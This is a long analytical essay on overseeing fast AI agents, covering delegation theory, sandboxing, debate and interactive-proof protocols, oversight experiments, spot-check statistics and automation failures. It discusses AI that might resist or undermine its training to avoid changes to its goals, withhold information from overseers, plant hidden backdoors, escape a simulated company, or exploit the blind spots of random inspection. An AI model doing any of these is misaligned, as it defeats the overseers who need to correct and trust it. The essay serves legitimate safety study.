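Two other results look more relevant. The sooner a project loses its value, the less time the manager spends investigating it and the more likely she is to approve it on trust, so overseers of faster processes will tend to check less before approving. And a subordinate whose aims differ enough from his manager's will tell her less if she can overrule him, because his information helps her find a project she prefers to his. An overseer's power to overrule an agent might therefore make its reports worse, at least if the agent has aims of its own.

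Aghion and Tirole describe an overloaded manager as losing control. They also describe managers who build a reputation for leaving minor matters alone and intervening in important ones, which they distinguish from rubber-stamping. It seems odd to call this a loss of control, since these managers have decided what to give up. The overloaded manager hasn't made that choice, and she approves projects she would reject if she understood them. Similarly, the slow chief executive's staff settle things even though nobody disputes her right to settle them. Still, the overloaded manager can investigate any proposal she likes, and in the model she knows α, so she can work out how much she will lose through her ignorance.

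An overseer of AI agents doesn't know α and can estimate it only from the proposals she looks into, which are one in ten in the third row of the table. The model also assumes that the subordinate's favourite project never leaves her worse off than doing nothing. If some of his proposals could be disasters, she may do better to refuse any she hasn't checked, but then her throughput limits the whole process again.

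### Strategy for people, tactics for machines

An overseer can easily lose real authority, as the journalist Timothy B. Lee found while testing Claude Code, an AI agent that runs commands on its user's computer. It asked his permission before doing anything potentially harmful. But Lee writes in *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard* (Understanding AI, 2025) that he often didn't understand the actions it proposed or the reasons for them, and that the requests became so annoying that he gave it blanket permission for many common commands.

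Lee is nonetheless optimistic. He made the earlier prediction that generals will go on choosing where to fight, and he expects a similar division of labour in companies, which already delegate to employees who might put their own interests first. He relies mainly on limiting what agents can access. Claude Code could reach only the files in its working folder, so letting it edit files freely was fairly safe. OpenAI's Codex and Google's Jules run each agent in a separate virtual machine, a simulated computer meant to stop it affecting anything outside. Security engineers call this the principle of least privilege. Lee thinks it suits software better than people, because an employee does many jobs and needs broad access, while a company can create a fresh copy of an agent for each task and delete it if the result is bad. Using separate copies also brings a group of agents closer to Simon's condition,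 because they interact less.

For high-stakes decisions, Lee relies on a sequence that organisations already use, in which someone writes a proposal and others review it before anyone carries it out. Architects draw up blueprints before a company builds a factory, and medical researchers submit a study plan to a review board before a trial starts.

This is a good answer to part of the specification problem, because the overseer doesn't have to think of everything beforehand. In Lee's example, a chief executive looks at a factory blueprint, realises that she left an important design goal out of her instructions, and can add it before construction begins. Lee expects this to remain useful however clever the agents become, because people will still know things that no machine has access to, such as what a customer said in a private conversation.

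How much a review contributes depends on what the reviewer can send back. Picking one of a million possible factory designs takes about 20 bits. If an AI system submits four designs, the reviewer's choice among them supplies two of those bits, and the system supplies the other 18. This saves her work if the system shares her taste, but otherwise the system has made most of the decision before she sees anything. Lee's executive can contribute more because she can reply with comments and ask for a new design.

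Lee wrote partly in response to a 2024 paper by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other AI researchers, who warned that organisations might have to cut back on expensive human checks or lose to rivals that did. He points out that banks and health care companies could already work much faster with less review, but keep it because a serious mistake costs them more than the delay. He also expects the last step to take as long as it does now. If an AI system designs a factory in five minutes and builders need 18 months, a month of review adds less than 6% to the total.

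That point is much weaker for software. If an agent writes a change in five minutes and it could go live ten minutes later, eight hours of review make the job take 33 times as long. Lee has to argue instead that mistakes are easy to reverse, since programmers can undo a bad change quickly and a company can release it to 1% of users first. He accepts that the balance differs between companies, and that a video game start-up might skip formal review. So his argument gives good reason to expect careful oversight only where the people who sign off bear the consequences of mistakes.

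Some commenters on Understanding AI thought Lee had chosen an easy case. One asked whether you would want a bodyguard who has to check each decision with a slow supervisor, especially if your enemy's machines had no such restraint. Lee agreed that physical combat is one of the harder cases and that automating some of its decisions will have bad consequences, but he still relied on his prediction about generals. That answer works if the consequences of a tactical decision stay tactical, but a drone that fires on the wrong target at a border could start a war that no general chose.

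Another reader expected people to defer to anything their employers call "superhuman", just as some lawyers and academics have already accepted false statements from AI. Lee replied that courts punished some of those lawyers and that the profession learned to double-check. But the profession learned because other people found the false statements and the damage was small enough to recover from. An AI agent could make mistakes that nobody finds, or that do too much damage to recover from.

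Lee does least to answer the objection that a sufficiently capable system could break out of its sandbox or persuade people to approve its plans. He says he doesn't really believe in superintelligence. His case therefore covers only agents that his safeguards can contain, and he and his critics disagree largely about how long those safeguards will be enough.

### Steering a large learner with a small signal

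The overseer can also train the delegate by rewarding some of its behaviour, rather than putting her goals into words. A million judgements of "good" or "bad" carry at most a million bits, or 125 kilobytes. This small signal can still shape a very large learner, because the learner can get most of its knowledge from the world and needs the reward mainly to learn what to use that knowledge for.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks human brains work roughly like this. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, which he revised in January 2026, he divides the brain in two. More than 90% of it by volume, including the cortex, begins life producing useless output and learns everything from experience. He calls this the Learning Subsystem. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, comes with built-in reactions and sends rewards and other training signals to the larger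 part. He calls it the Steering Subsystem. Humans and squirrels may have similar learning algorithms, on his account, but a squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts in autumn and a human's rewards high social status. (He says this is oversimplified.)

The smaller system has no direct access to the concepts the larger one learns, such as debt or popularity. It relies on crude senses of its own, such as a circuit in a mouse's brainstem that detects birds and makes the mouse run away. Byrnes argues that evolution couldn't have wired this escape reaction to the visual cortex, because that part of the brain learns from scratch and the genes can't specify in advance which of its neurons will represent a bird. An overseer who wanted to reward an AI system for using a particular concept would have a similar difficulty, because she would first have to find where the system represents it.

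Byrnes takes this example of a small, simple system steering a much larger and cleverer one to show that a learner's intelligence doesn't determine what it wants. High-functioning sociopaths, for example, seem to lack some of the usual social instincts and yet understand the world well. Engineers could therefore give a brain-like AI almost any drive, such as increasing a company's bank balance, and he expects inhuman and dangerous motives unless people work to prevent them. He also lists a drive to do whatever a human supervisor wants, but notes that nobody knows how to implement it. His series, *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, treats the safe use of such an AI as an open technical problem. According to a summary of *new version of intro to brain like agi safety*, he doesn't count today's language models as artificial general intelligence, so his argument concerns a kind of system that developers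 haven't yet built.

The shaping can go wrong because the learner forms goals of its own. In the discussion under another of his posts, *inner alignment in the brain*, Byrnes gives the example of a person wanting to get out of debt. Rewards influenced that goal but didn't determine it, and the system that sent them has no concept of debt. He finds it hard to say how reliable the process is. Nearly everyone learns to speak, which he thinks requires the older system to mark speech sounds as important, so some kinds of steering work almost every time. He thinks humans and animals provide no strong evidence either way on whether a designer could make such a learner reliably pursue a goal chosen in advance.

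A learner that understands its own training may also resist it. Byrnes says that if he thought reading nihilistic philosophers might stop him caring about the future, he would be reluctant to read them. A reader worried that a much stronger cortex would trick the older system, either to get more reward or to avoid further changes to its goals, and Byrnes agreed completely. He expects that without careful effort, the learner's values will become fixed once it is clever enough to undermine the system that steers it.

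He suggested two approaches, though he wasn't confident that either would work. The steering system could be complex, for example many fast copies of a weaker AI with tools for reading the learner's internal states. Or designers could train the learner from the start not to want to undermine its steering. The overseer couldn't prevent the failure he fears by sending more rewards of the same kind, because low throughput doesn't cause it.

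### Agents made of agents

In cascade control, the inner loop has no aims. Aghion and Tirole give both levels aims but mostly treat the degree of agreement between those aims as fixed. Neither theory describes a hierarchy whose levels change each other's aims, though training changes a model's aims and a long career can change an employee's.

Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, writes in *Hierarchical Agency* that he knows of no good mathematical theory of such hierarchies. He is interested in agents composed of other agents, such as companies made of departments or states made of citizens. To decide whether a group counts as an agent, he asks whether attributing beliefs and goals to it helps predict its behaviour. A company usually passes this test, and a crowd in a shopping centre probably doesn't.

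He wants a theory that describes every level with the same kind of mathematical object. A theory in which agents vote to produce a contract wouldn't qualify, because a contract isn't an agent. The theory should also cover conflict between levels, wholes that gain power at their parts' expense, and goals that one level has about another, such as a company wanting more loyal employees. He compares the present to the time before game theory, when generals, gamblers and moral philosophers each knew something about conflict and cooperation but nobody had put that knowledge into one mathematical form.

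Kulveit adds that the higher level, in his sense, needn't be the more powerful one. For example, a university's Tea Appreciation Society is a weak agent made of its members. Similarly, a committee that sits above 30,000 AI agents on an organisation chart may be the weakest agent in the company, and the AI agents and their managers may together pursue something that nobody on the committee chose.

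One commenter doubted that a single theory would help much, since economists and psychologists understand complex systems with many partial tools. The commenter thought the main issue was still whether the agents at the top have the right goals. Kulveit answered that a mathematical account of how values should develop would hold up better as AI systems become more intelligent. So far he has described what the theory should do but hasn't produced it. Nobody can yet calculate whether a goal that an overseer gives to a large group of agents will stay the same after they divide up the work.

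### Understanding a goal and sharing it

The specification premise is therefore too strong if it means that an overseer lacks the throughput to say what she wants. She has more than enough, and new kinds of case may arise slowly enough for her to keep up. But she can't be sure that the delegate interprets her instructions as she meant them or shares the goals they describe, and giving more instructions may not help with either problem.

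A delegate that shares the overseer's goal but has misunderstood it will at least help correct the mistake. It still might not notice the mistake, and copies of one model are likely to misread a rule in the same way. Suppose a group of agents makes a million decisions a day and misapplies a rule in one case out of a thousand, which adds up to 7,000 errors a week. An overseer who reads fifty random decisions a week has about a 5% chance each week of seeing an error. On average, she would take about twenty weeks to find one, and by then the agents would have made about 140,000.

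The overseer could do much better by asking one agent, before the work begins, how it would handle a set of awkward examples. If all the copies misread the rule in the same way, testing one might reveal the mistake in an afternoon. But an agent that understood her goal and didn't share it could still get every example right.

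## Can an overseer check work it could not follow step by step?

Most people need several minutes with pencil and paper to find two whole numbers above one whose product is 8,051, but checking that 83 and 97 are right takes one multiplication. Drawing up a school timetable without clashes can take weeks, but anyone can check it for a teacher who is due in two rooms at once. For work like this, an overseer doesn't need to know how an agent found its answer or whether it shares her goals, since a wrong answer fails the check either way.

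Other claims have no obvious check. If the agent says no timetable could use fewer classrooms, it seems she would have to look at every possible timetable. Theorists have found ways to check many claims like this one, but under conditions that an AI agent's work often doesn't meet.

### Questioning a prover

In an *interactive proof*, a weak *verifier* questions a strong *prover* who may be lying. Suppose a wine taster claims that two bottles hold different wines, but the overseer can't taste any difference. For each glass, she tosses a coin to choose a bottle, pours where he can't see, and asks him which bottle the wine came from. If the wines differ and he can tell them apart, he will be right every time. If they are the same, he can only guess, and his chance of being right twenty times in a row is about one in a million. So if he gets twenty glasses right, she has good reason to believe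 the wines differ, even though she still can't taste the difference.

An interactive proof guarantees that an honest prover with a true claim will convince the verifier, and that no prover, however clever, will convince her of a false claim except with a small probability, which she can reduce by asking more questions. The verifier doesn't have to assume that the prover is honest, but she does have to follow the procedure. In this example, the taster must also have no way to find out how the coin landed, because he would pass every time if he could see the bottles.

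Around 1990, theorists proved that this kind of questioning can settle any exactly defined problem that a computer could solve using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. This holds even if solving the problem would take an astronomically long time. The claim about classrooms is one such problem.

These proofs make a single error show up almost everywhere. Suppose two offices want to check that their copies of a list of 101 numbers match. Each office uses its numbers as the coefficients of a polynomial of degree 100, and both evaluate their polynomials at the same random point. Two different polynomials of this degree agree at no more than 100 points. If the offices draw the point from a million possibilities, lists that differ anywhere will give different values at least 99.99% of the time. Comparing a few random entries would probably miss a single difference.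 Interactive proofs apply this idea to the record of a whole computation.

Interactive proofs need an exact mathematical definition of the problem, and "Is this contract fair?" doesn't have one. The overseer can only ask a person, whose judgement the theory has to treat as a black box. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that the main theorems about interactive proofs are false for computations that consult a black box. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) explains why. If the result depends on every one of a million judgements being correct, the verifier has to check them all, because a wrong judgement doesn't show up in the others and a partial check could miss it.

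### Two debaters and one small step

One way around this problem is to add a second prover who tries to refute the first. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems on a zero-sum game in which two of them answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which one said the most true and useful things. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie" in this game. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether this holds in a given setting.

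Debate saves the judge work by narrowing the dispute. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. Alice has written a long change to a program, and Bob says one function in it returns the wrong value for a certain input. Alice defends the function by tracing its calculation. Bob picks the line where the program calls a library and says the library doesn't behave as she assumes. Alice cites the library's documentation, and Bob replies that the company runs a different version. The judge can now settle the dispute by looking up the version number, without reading the program.

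An example from Irving and colleagues shows how quickly the narrowing can work. Suppose Alice claims there are 78,499 primes below a million, one too many. She has to split her total between the lower and upper halves of the range. At least one of the two counts must be wrong, and Bob picks out a wrong one. Alice then splits that half, and after 20 rounds they are down to a single number. The judge only has to check that Alice's counts add up in each round and whether the last number is prime. A range a thousand times longer would take ten more rounds.

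Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculate how many bits such a judge has to read. In their method, Alice writes down the result of every step of a calculation and Bob points to one step that he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's message, Alice's result for that step, and the two inputs to it. If the calculation has s steps, that comes to at most

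log₂ s + 3 bits

For a trillion steps, this is about 43 bits, or just over four seconds at Zheng and Meister's ten bits per second. This is probably the most favourable result for an overseer with low throughput, but it assumes debaters of unlimited ability and a judge who already knows how the steps fit together. Each step is also a simple logical operation, and a judge would take much longer to decide whether a clause in a contract is ambiguous.

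Complexity theory describes what a judge gains from debate. A judge working alone can settle questions that she can work out in a reasonable time. One AI system that proposes answers lets her also settle questions whose answers are easy to check, such as whether a timetable without clashes exists. Two debaters who play perfectly let her settle every question that a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory. Interactive proofs with one prover can settle the same questions, but the result for debate still holds when the judge is a black box. Irving and colleagues present the debate result as an analogy and don't expect practical training methods to achieve as much.

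### When the honest side can't afford to win

To say which half of Alice's count is wrong, Bob has to count the primes himself. That is easy up to a million, but no computer could do it for a range that ends at a thousand-digit number. The 2018 result avoids this difficulty by assuming the debaters have unlimited computing power. With real machines, a liar could win because establishing the truth would take too much computation.

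Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) designed *doubly-efficient debate* to solve this problem. In their protocols, the honest debater needs little more computation than it would take to do the task, and can win even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the work is, so a person could check a long contract by reading a small, fixed number of sentences. The protocols only work if the debaters can write out their whole argument in steps that people could check if they had the time.

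The kind of debate in the prime example avoids that drawback, because the debaters only expand the part they disagree about. But it suffers from the *obfuscated arguments problem*, in which a dishonest debater makes an argument with a flaw that neither side can find. For example, a standard test quickly shows that the product of two huge primes isn't prime, but nobody knows a practical way to find the factors. Alice claims that such a number is prime. She divides the possible values of the smaller factor into ten ranges and says that none contains it. Bob knows that one of the ten claims is false but can't tell which. If he has to choose one to challenge, he will probably choose a true one, and Alice will win.

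In *prover-estimator debate*, the protocol in the 2025 paper, Bob gives a probability for each of Alice's claims instead of having to find the flaw. Alice then has to pick a claim where his probability is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. In the example, Bob gives each range a 90% chance of containing no factor. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she will probably pick a range that doesn't contain it, where Bob is wrong by only ten percentage points. If she divides that range into ten and repeats the step, his error falls to about one point. Her reward depends on the size of his error, so she gains very little from a flaw she can't locate.

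The protocol can reject correct arguments, though. Bob can defeat an argument by doubting each of many claims slightly, so a correct argument is only sure to win if it has *stability*, meaning that small doubts about its parts leave the conclusion in little doubt. If two-thirds of published trials support a drug, most will still support it after serious flaws are found in a few. A conclusion that needs 100 separate claims to be true is much more fragile. If each claim has a 1% chance of being false, those chances could add up to certainty that one of them is false. Rejecting such arguments is safer than accepting them, but an overseer could lose a lot of good work this way. The theory is also still changing. An earlier preprint defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong, and three of the authors found and fixed the error.

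Chen and colleagues object that debate needs two equally able models, at least one of them truthful, which may be unrealistic. They return to a single untrusted prover and show that interactive proofs can work even with human judgements if the result is *robust*, meaning that changing a small share of the judgements wouldn't change it. If the result would survive changes to 1% of them, the number of judgements the verifier must check depends mainly on that 1%, not on the length of the work. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) looks for proofs that take less work by using the overseer's control over running the prover, which the verifier in the classical theory lacks.

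### Debate in experiments

Irving and colleagues ran a first experiment in 2018 that used no language. Two programs, the debaters, saw a handwritten digit, and one had to argue for a wrong answer. They took turns revealing pixels to a third program, the judge, which saw nothing else of the image. Given six random pixels, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When the debaters chose the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time if the liar had to commit to one wrong digit at the start, and 74.4% if it didn't. However, the debaters couldn't lie about the pixels, so the judge could rely on every pixel it saw.

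Studies of debate between language models gave mixed results up to 2024. Most compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for an answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) summarises two studies from 2024. Khan and colleagues found that debate helped when the debaters could read a passage hidden from the judge, while Kenton and colleagues found weak or no effects when the judge could see everything. So some of the early benefit probably came from debaters quoting useful evidence rather than from better checking.

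Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal hid nothing from the judge in their own experiment. One model solved a programming problem or an abstract visual puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and the judge, a weaker model, decided whether it was correct. The table shows how the judge's score changed compared with consultancy. The score gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions, so a judge can't do well by approving everything.

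| Solver and critic | Judge | Task | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 |

The last two changes are too small to distinguish from chance. In the successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. This explanation of when debate works is tentative because it rests on only five pairings. Most of the gain came from the judge approving fewer wrong solutions. A single critique did nearly as well as a debate with rebuttals, which helps an overseer with little time to read.

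*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent test with human judges, with 507 people across its experiments. Participants chose between two statements about a little-known scientific or technical development, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debate was at most 600 words long, which takes about two and a half minutes to read. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate, but did not change significantly with consultancy (51.3% to 48.8%). Weighted voting by groups of judges did best, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%.

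These gains are real but modest. The study was designed so that about half the participants held a mistaken general belief about the topic, which helps explain the low starting accuracy. A coin toss would be right 50% of the time, so an overseer who is right 58% of the time after a debate can't safely approve much on that basis. AI judges started higher but didn't reliably improve. GPT-5.2 rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that fall could be due to chance.

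Human judges are also biased. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) classified the reasons judges gave for their verdicts. Those who relied on physical evidence seemed to be right more often, but no type of reasoning protected judges from the biases studied. The format may matter too. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the weakest AI judge did 6.3% better on average when two models worked through their disagreement together than when they debated, but stronger judges did slightly worse.

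Overseers often don't have a second debater. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person using an AI system usually has to decide whether to accept one model's answer, a setup called consultancy. In experiments where the consultant argues for a wrong answer half the time, judges do worse with consultancy than with debate.

### Weaker models guarding stronger ones

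Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how well checking works as the gap in ability between overseer and overseen grows. They had language models play four games in which a guard tries to stop or catch an opponent. They rated the models with Elo scores, the chess rating system, in which a player 400 points behind can expect to win about one game in eleven. They then fitted lines relating each model's skill in a game to its general ability, and used them to estimate the chance of successful oversight when the opponent is 400 points ahead in general ability.

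| Game | The guard's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the right answer after hearing both sides | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one hidden killer among six players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw planted in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

Debate looks much the best partly because a judge who chose at random would score 50% there, while a random guard would almost never win the other games. A better reason for optimism about debate is that more able judges did better, while more able debaters were no better at fooling them. In Backdoor Code, attackers gained more from extra ability than guards did, because more able attackers more often produced backdoors that worked. They were no better at hiding them.

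The estimates already allow for *nested oversight*, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks an even stronger one. Smaller gaps make each check easier, but every check has to succeed. If three independent checks each work 90% of the time, all three will work only about 73% of the time.

We shouldn't take these percentages as forecasts, because they come from fitted lines and from models released by early 2025 that researchers had told to play a role. The planted backdoors were also often obvious to people. The more useful finding is that results depend heavily on the task, so success at judging debates is weak evidence that an overseer could catch sabotage in code.

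### Spot checks

An overseer with too little time to check everything can inspect a random sample. If she inspects a share q of all actions and the process takes k bad ones, the chance that every bad action escapes her is

(1 − q)ᵏ

| Share inspected | 1 bad action | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 1% | 99% | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 10% | 90% | 35% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
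| 50% | 50% | 0.1% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

An overseer who checks a random 1% of actions will probably notice a fault that recurs a hundred times and will almost certainly notice one that recurs a thousand times. But she has a 99% chance of missing a single bad action, and she would have to inspect 95% of all actions to have a 95% chance of catching it. Random checks therefore work well for common mistakes but poorly for rare ones, however severe.

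The formula also underestimates how often bad actions escape, because it assumes that she recognises every one she inspects. If she recognises only half of them, the chance that a hundred bad actions all escape rises from 37% to 61%. It further assumes that the process can't predict which actions she will inspect. Inspecting even 1% of actions can also take many people. Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August 2026, and inspecting 1% of them at ten seconds each would occupy more than 170 people full-time.

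A clean sample can also be falsely reassuring. If the overseer inspects 300 random actions and finds nothing wrong, she can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all actions are bad. In a day of a million actions, nearly 10,000 could still be bad.

Spot checks might do more by deterring a process that expects punishment, but deterrence also works better against repeated offences. If each theft has a 1% chance of being caught, an agent that plans a hundred small thefts has a 63% chance of being caught at least once. A single large theft still carries only a 1% chance, so the penalty would have to be about 99 times the gain for the theft to lose on average. We don't know whether a comparable penalty exists for an AI system. If it does, random inspection could still push a calculating agent away from many small offences and towards one big one.

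Spot checks are enough when a result meets Chen and colleagues' condition of robustness. An average over a million customer ratings meets it, because a few false ratings barely change the average. But when a single action can do all the damage, such as leaking a password, an overseer has to check every action of that kind rather than a random sample, as with the thirty payments to new suppliers in the earlier example.

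### Too late, or no clear test

Checking an action afterwards can't undo a payment to a thief or unsend an email. The overseer can hold an action until she has checked it, but then the process has to wait for her. If she takes two and a half minutes to read a debate, that is a short delay when the process is designing a factory, but a very long one for an agent that acts every second.

Irving and colleagues avoid this delay by using debate mainly in training, where people judge the debates. The finished model then answers without a debate. Nobody checks the answer it gives, so the overseer has to trust that the training carries over to new cases. In the 2023 proposal by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the debate still runs when people use the model, but no human judges it, and the answer goes through unless the second model points out a flaw. The second model works much like a monitor that runs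 alongside the process.

Even a small risk of permanent failure adds up over repeated occasions. Engels and colleagues give a formula for this. If each occasion carries a 1% risk of losing control for good, the chance of still having control falls to one half after 69 occasions. An overseer could improve her odds by making each check more reliable or by having fewer occasions on which a failure would be permanent.

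Many goals also lack a clear test. Debate should handle such goals better than an ordinary interactive proof, because a debate can end with a human judgement. If an owner told an agent to make money, for example, a debate could establish whether the agent had misled a customer, and the owner could then say whether she minded. But researchers need to know the right answers to score an experiment, so there is little evidence about debate on questions whose answers nobody knows. Elasky and colleagues leave open whether their results extend beyond tasks that a program can mark.

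Even where a test exists, work can pass it without showing what the test was meant to measure. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) examines AI models that solve difficult science problems by shortcuts. A problem might call for careful mathematical analysis, and the model might instead find the number by repeatedly halving the range of possible answers. That would satisfy someone who only wanted the number, but the examiners wanted to know whether the model could do the analysis. Because every step in these shortcuts is correct, a program that looks for faulty steps detects them poorly, and only about 42% of the solutions it flags are shortcuts.

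## What happens when people supervise systems faster than they are?

People who supervise fast machines often neither read the information they receive nor act on it, but debate, interactive proofs and spot checks all assume an overseer who does both. Long before AI agents existed, psychologists and regulators studied the reasons for these failures, mostly in control rooms, cockpits and financial markets.

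### The ironies of automation

The classic account is *Ironies of Automation* (1983) by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied the operators of industrial plants. Designers automate a process partly because they consider people unreliable. But they can only automate the tasks they understand well enough to program, so operators still have to do the tasks that were too hard to automate and take over when the machine fails.

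An operator who takes over only when the automatic controller fails faces the hardest cases with the least practice. Suppose she deals with all 100 of a plant's faults each year. If a new controller handles the 98 easiest, she practises only twice a year, on the faults it couldn't handle. She also needs to know what the plant is doing when she takes over. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who suddenly has to take over a failing plant doesn't have that time.

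Asking the operator to watch the controller in the meantime doesn't solve the problem. Bainbridge cited vigilance research that found even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. She also pointed out that if a computer decides faster than a person, or weighs more factors, the person can't check each decision in real time. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable, even though the designers may have brought in the computer because they didn't trust the operator's judgement.

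The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article, applies the argument to professional work. A lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI, instead of writing them, may get worse at noticing what a contract leaves out. The article gives no evidence that this happens to lawyers. It has better evidence on trust. In flight-simulator studies, error rates reached about 55% when the automation was wrong and the pilots had the information to notice.

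Bainbridge's argument doesn't depend on the machine's speed. A slow machine that rarely failed would have the same effect on its operator, and increasing the operator's throughput wouldn't restore a skill she had lost.

### Two failures in financial markets

Trading programs can act faster than the people supervising them. The standard account of the "Flash Crash" of May 6, 2010 is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a joint report by the staff of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). At 2:32 that afternoon, an investment firm started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The firm had set it to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. As prices fell, high-speed traders bought and resold contracts among themselves,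 which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, these traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.

At 2:45:28, the exchange's software stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and soon began to recover. At Zheng and Meister's rate, a person can make about 50 bits of decisions in five seconds, but no official had to make any, because the software started and ended the pause.

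People had more influence on the trading of individual shares, with worse results. Many firms' programs had stopped automatically so that staff could assess the situation. Some firms then withdrew from the market, which left few buyers. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices that differed by at least 60% from those a few minutes earlier, and exchanges and regulators later cancelled them. It was prudent for each firm to stop and think, but the market became less stable because many did so at the same time.

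Knight Capital, a large US stockbroker, had more time to act. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, Knight mistakenly left out one of its eight servers when it installed new trading software in the summer of 2012. On August 1, orders that reached that server set off a function that nobody had used for years. While handling 212 customer orders, Knight's system made about 4 million trades in 45 minutes, or nearly 1,500 a second. The firm lost more than $460 million, about $10 million a minute.

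Nobody could have inspected 1,500 trades a second, but staff could have caught the error without doing so. Knight's computers sent them 97 emails about it in the hour and a half before the market opened, starting at about 8:01. One person could have read them all in that time, but Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't look at them. Once trading began, the technical team tried to find the fault while the system kept sending orders. At one point they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which set off the old function there too. They sent the wrong instruction, but not for lack of bandwidth, since disconnecting the system would have needed only one bit.

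### Taking back the wheel

Drivers of partly automated cars sometimes have to take over within seconds. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues combined 129 studies of this in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019). Drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to respond to a request or event that required them to take over, though averages in individual experiments ranged from under a second to nearly 20 seconds. At 30 metres a second, a typical motorway speed, a car covers about 80 metres in 2.7 seconds.

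Drivers responded faster when the situation was urgent, when they had already practised a takeover in the same experiment, and when the car alerted them with a sound or vibration instead of only a visual signal or no signal. They responded more slowly when they were holding a device such as a phone or doing another task that needed their eyes. Reaction time therefore depends partly on attention, and designers can't treat it as fixed.

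The average also understates the danger, because the slowest drivers are more likely to have an accident than the average driver, and a driver who has touched the wheel may not yet understand the road ahead. Many of the studies also took place in simulators, where participants had more reason to expect something to happen than a driver has on her two-hundredth uneventful trip.

In most of these experiments, though, the car signaled when the driver had to act. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, call this kind of oversight *handover* and consider it less demanding than *error detection*, where the overseer must notice the problem without being alerted. People who review the work of AI agents usually have to do error detection.

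### More code for the same reviewers

Software companies offer some of the best evidence on how people supervise AI because they keep detailed records of who reviewed what. A developer who wants to change a program submits a *pull request*, which colleagues can review before someone merges it into the program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year, with the help of AI.

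The company reached the goal in the tenth month. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from an average of 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. By then the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI. Total volume rose to 3.1 times its earlier level because the company had also gained developers, while the number of human reviewers rose only 1.5 times.

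Combining this growth with the study's figures on review gives a rough picture of what happened to every 100 pull requests:

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a person | 89 | 211 |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | 99 |
| Reviewed by an automated system | 19 | 260 |

People commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, but the share that received a human comment fell from 39% to 21%, and the number that no person reviewed grew ninefold. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without commenting. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61, so a reviewer who approved twice as many had more than twice as much to read.

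The share of pull requests merged fell only slightly, from 91% to 85%. The share that were *reverts*, which undo an earlier change, declined a little. If human review had been the main protection against obvious faults, reverts should have risen as review became sparser. He and colleagues reasonably take these figures as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

It is weaker evidence that the remaining review was good. A change gets reverted only if it is bad and someone notices, so

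share reverted = share of merged changes that are bad × chance that someone notices and undoes them

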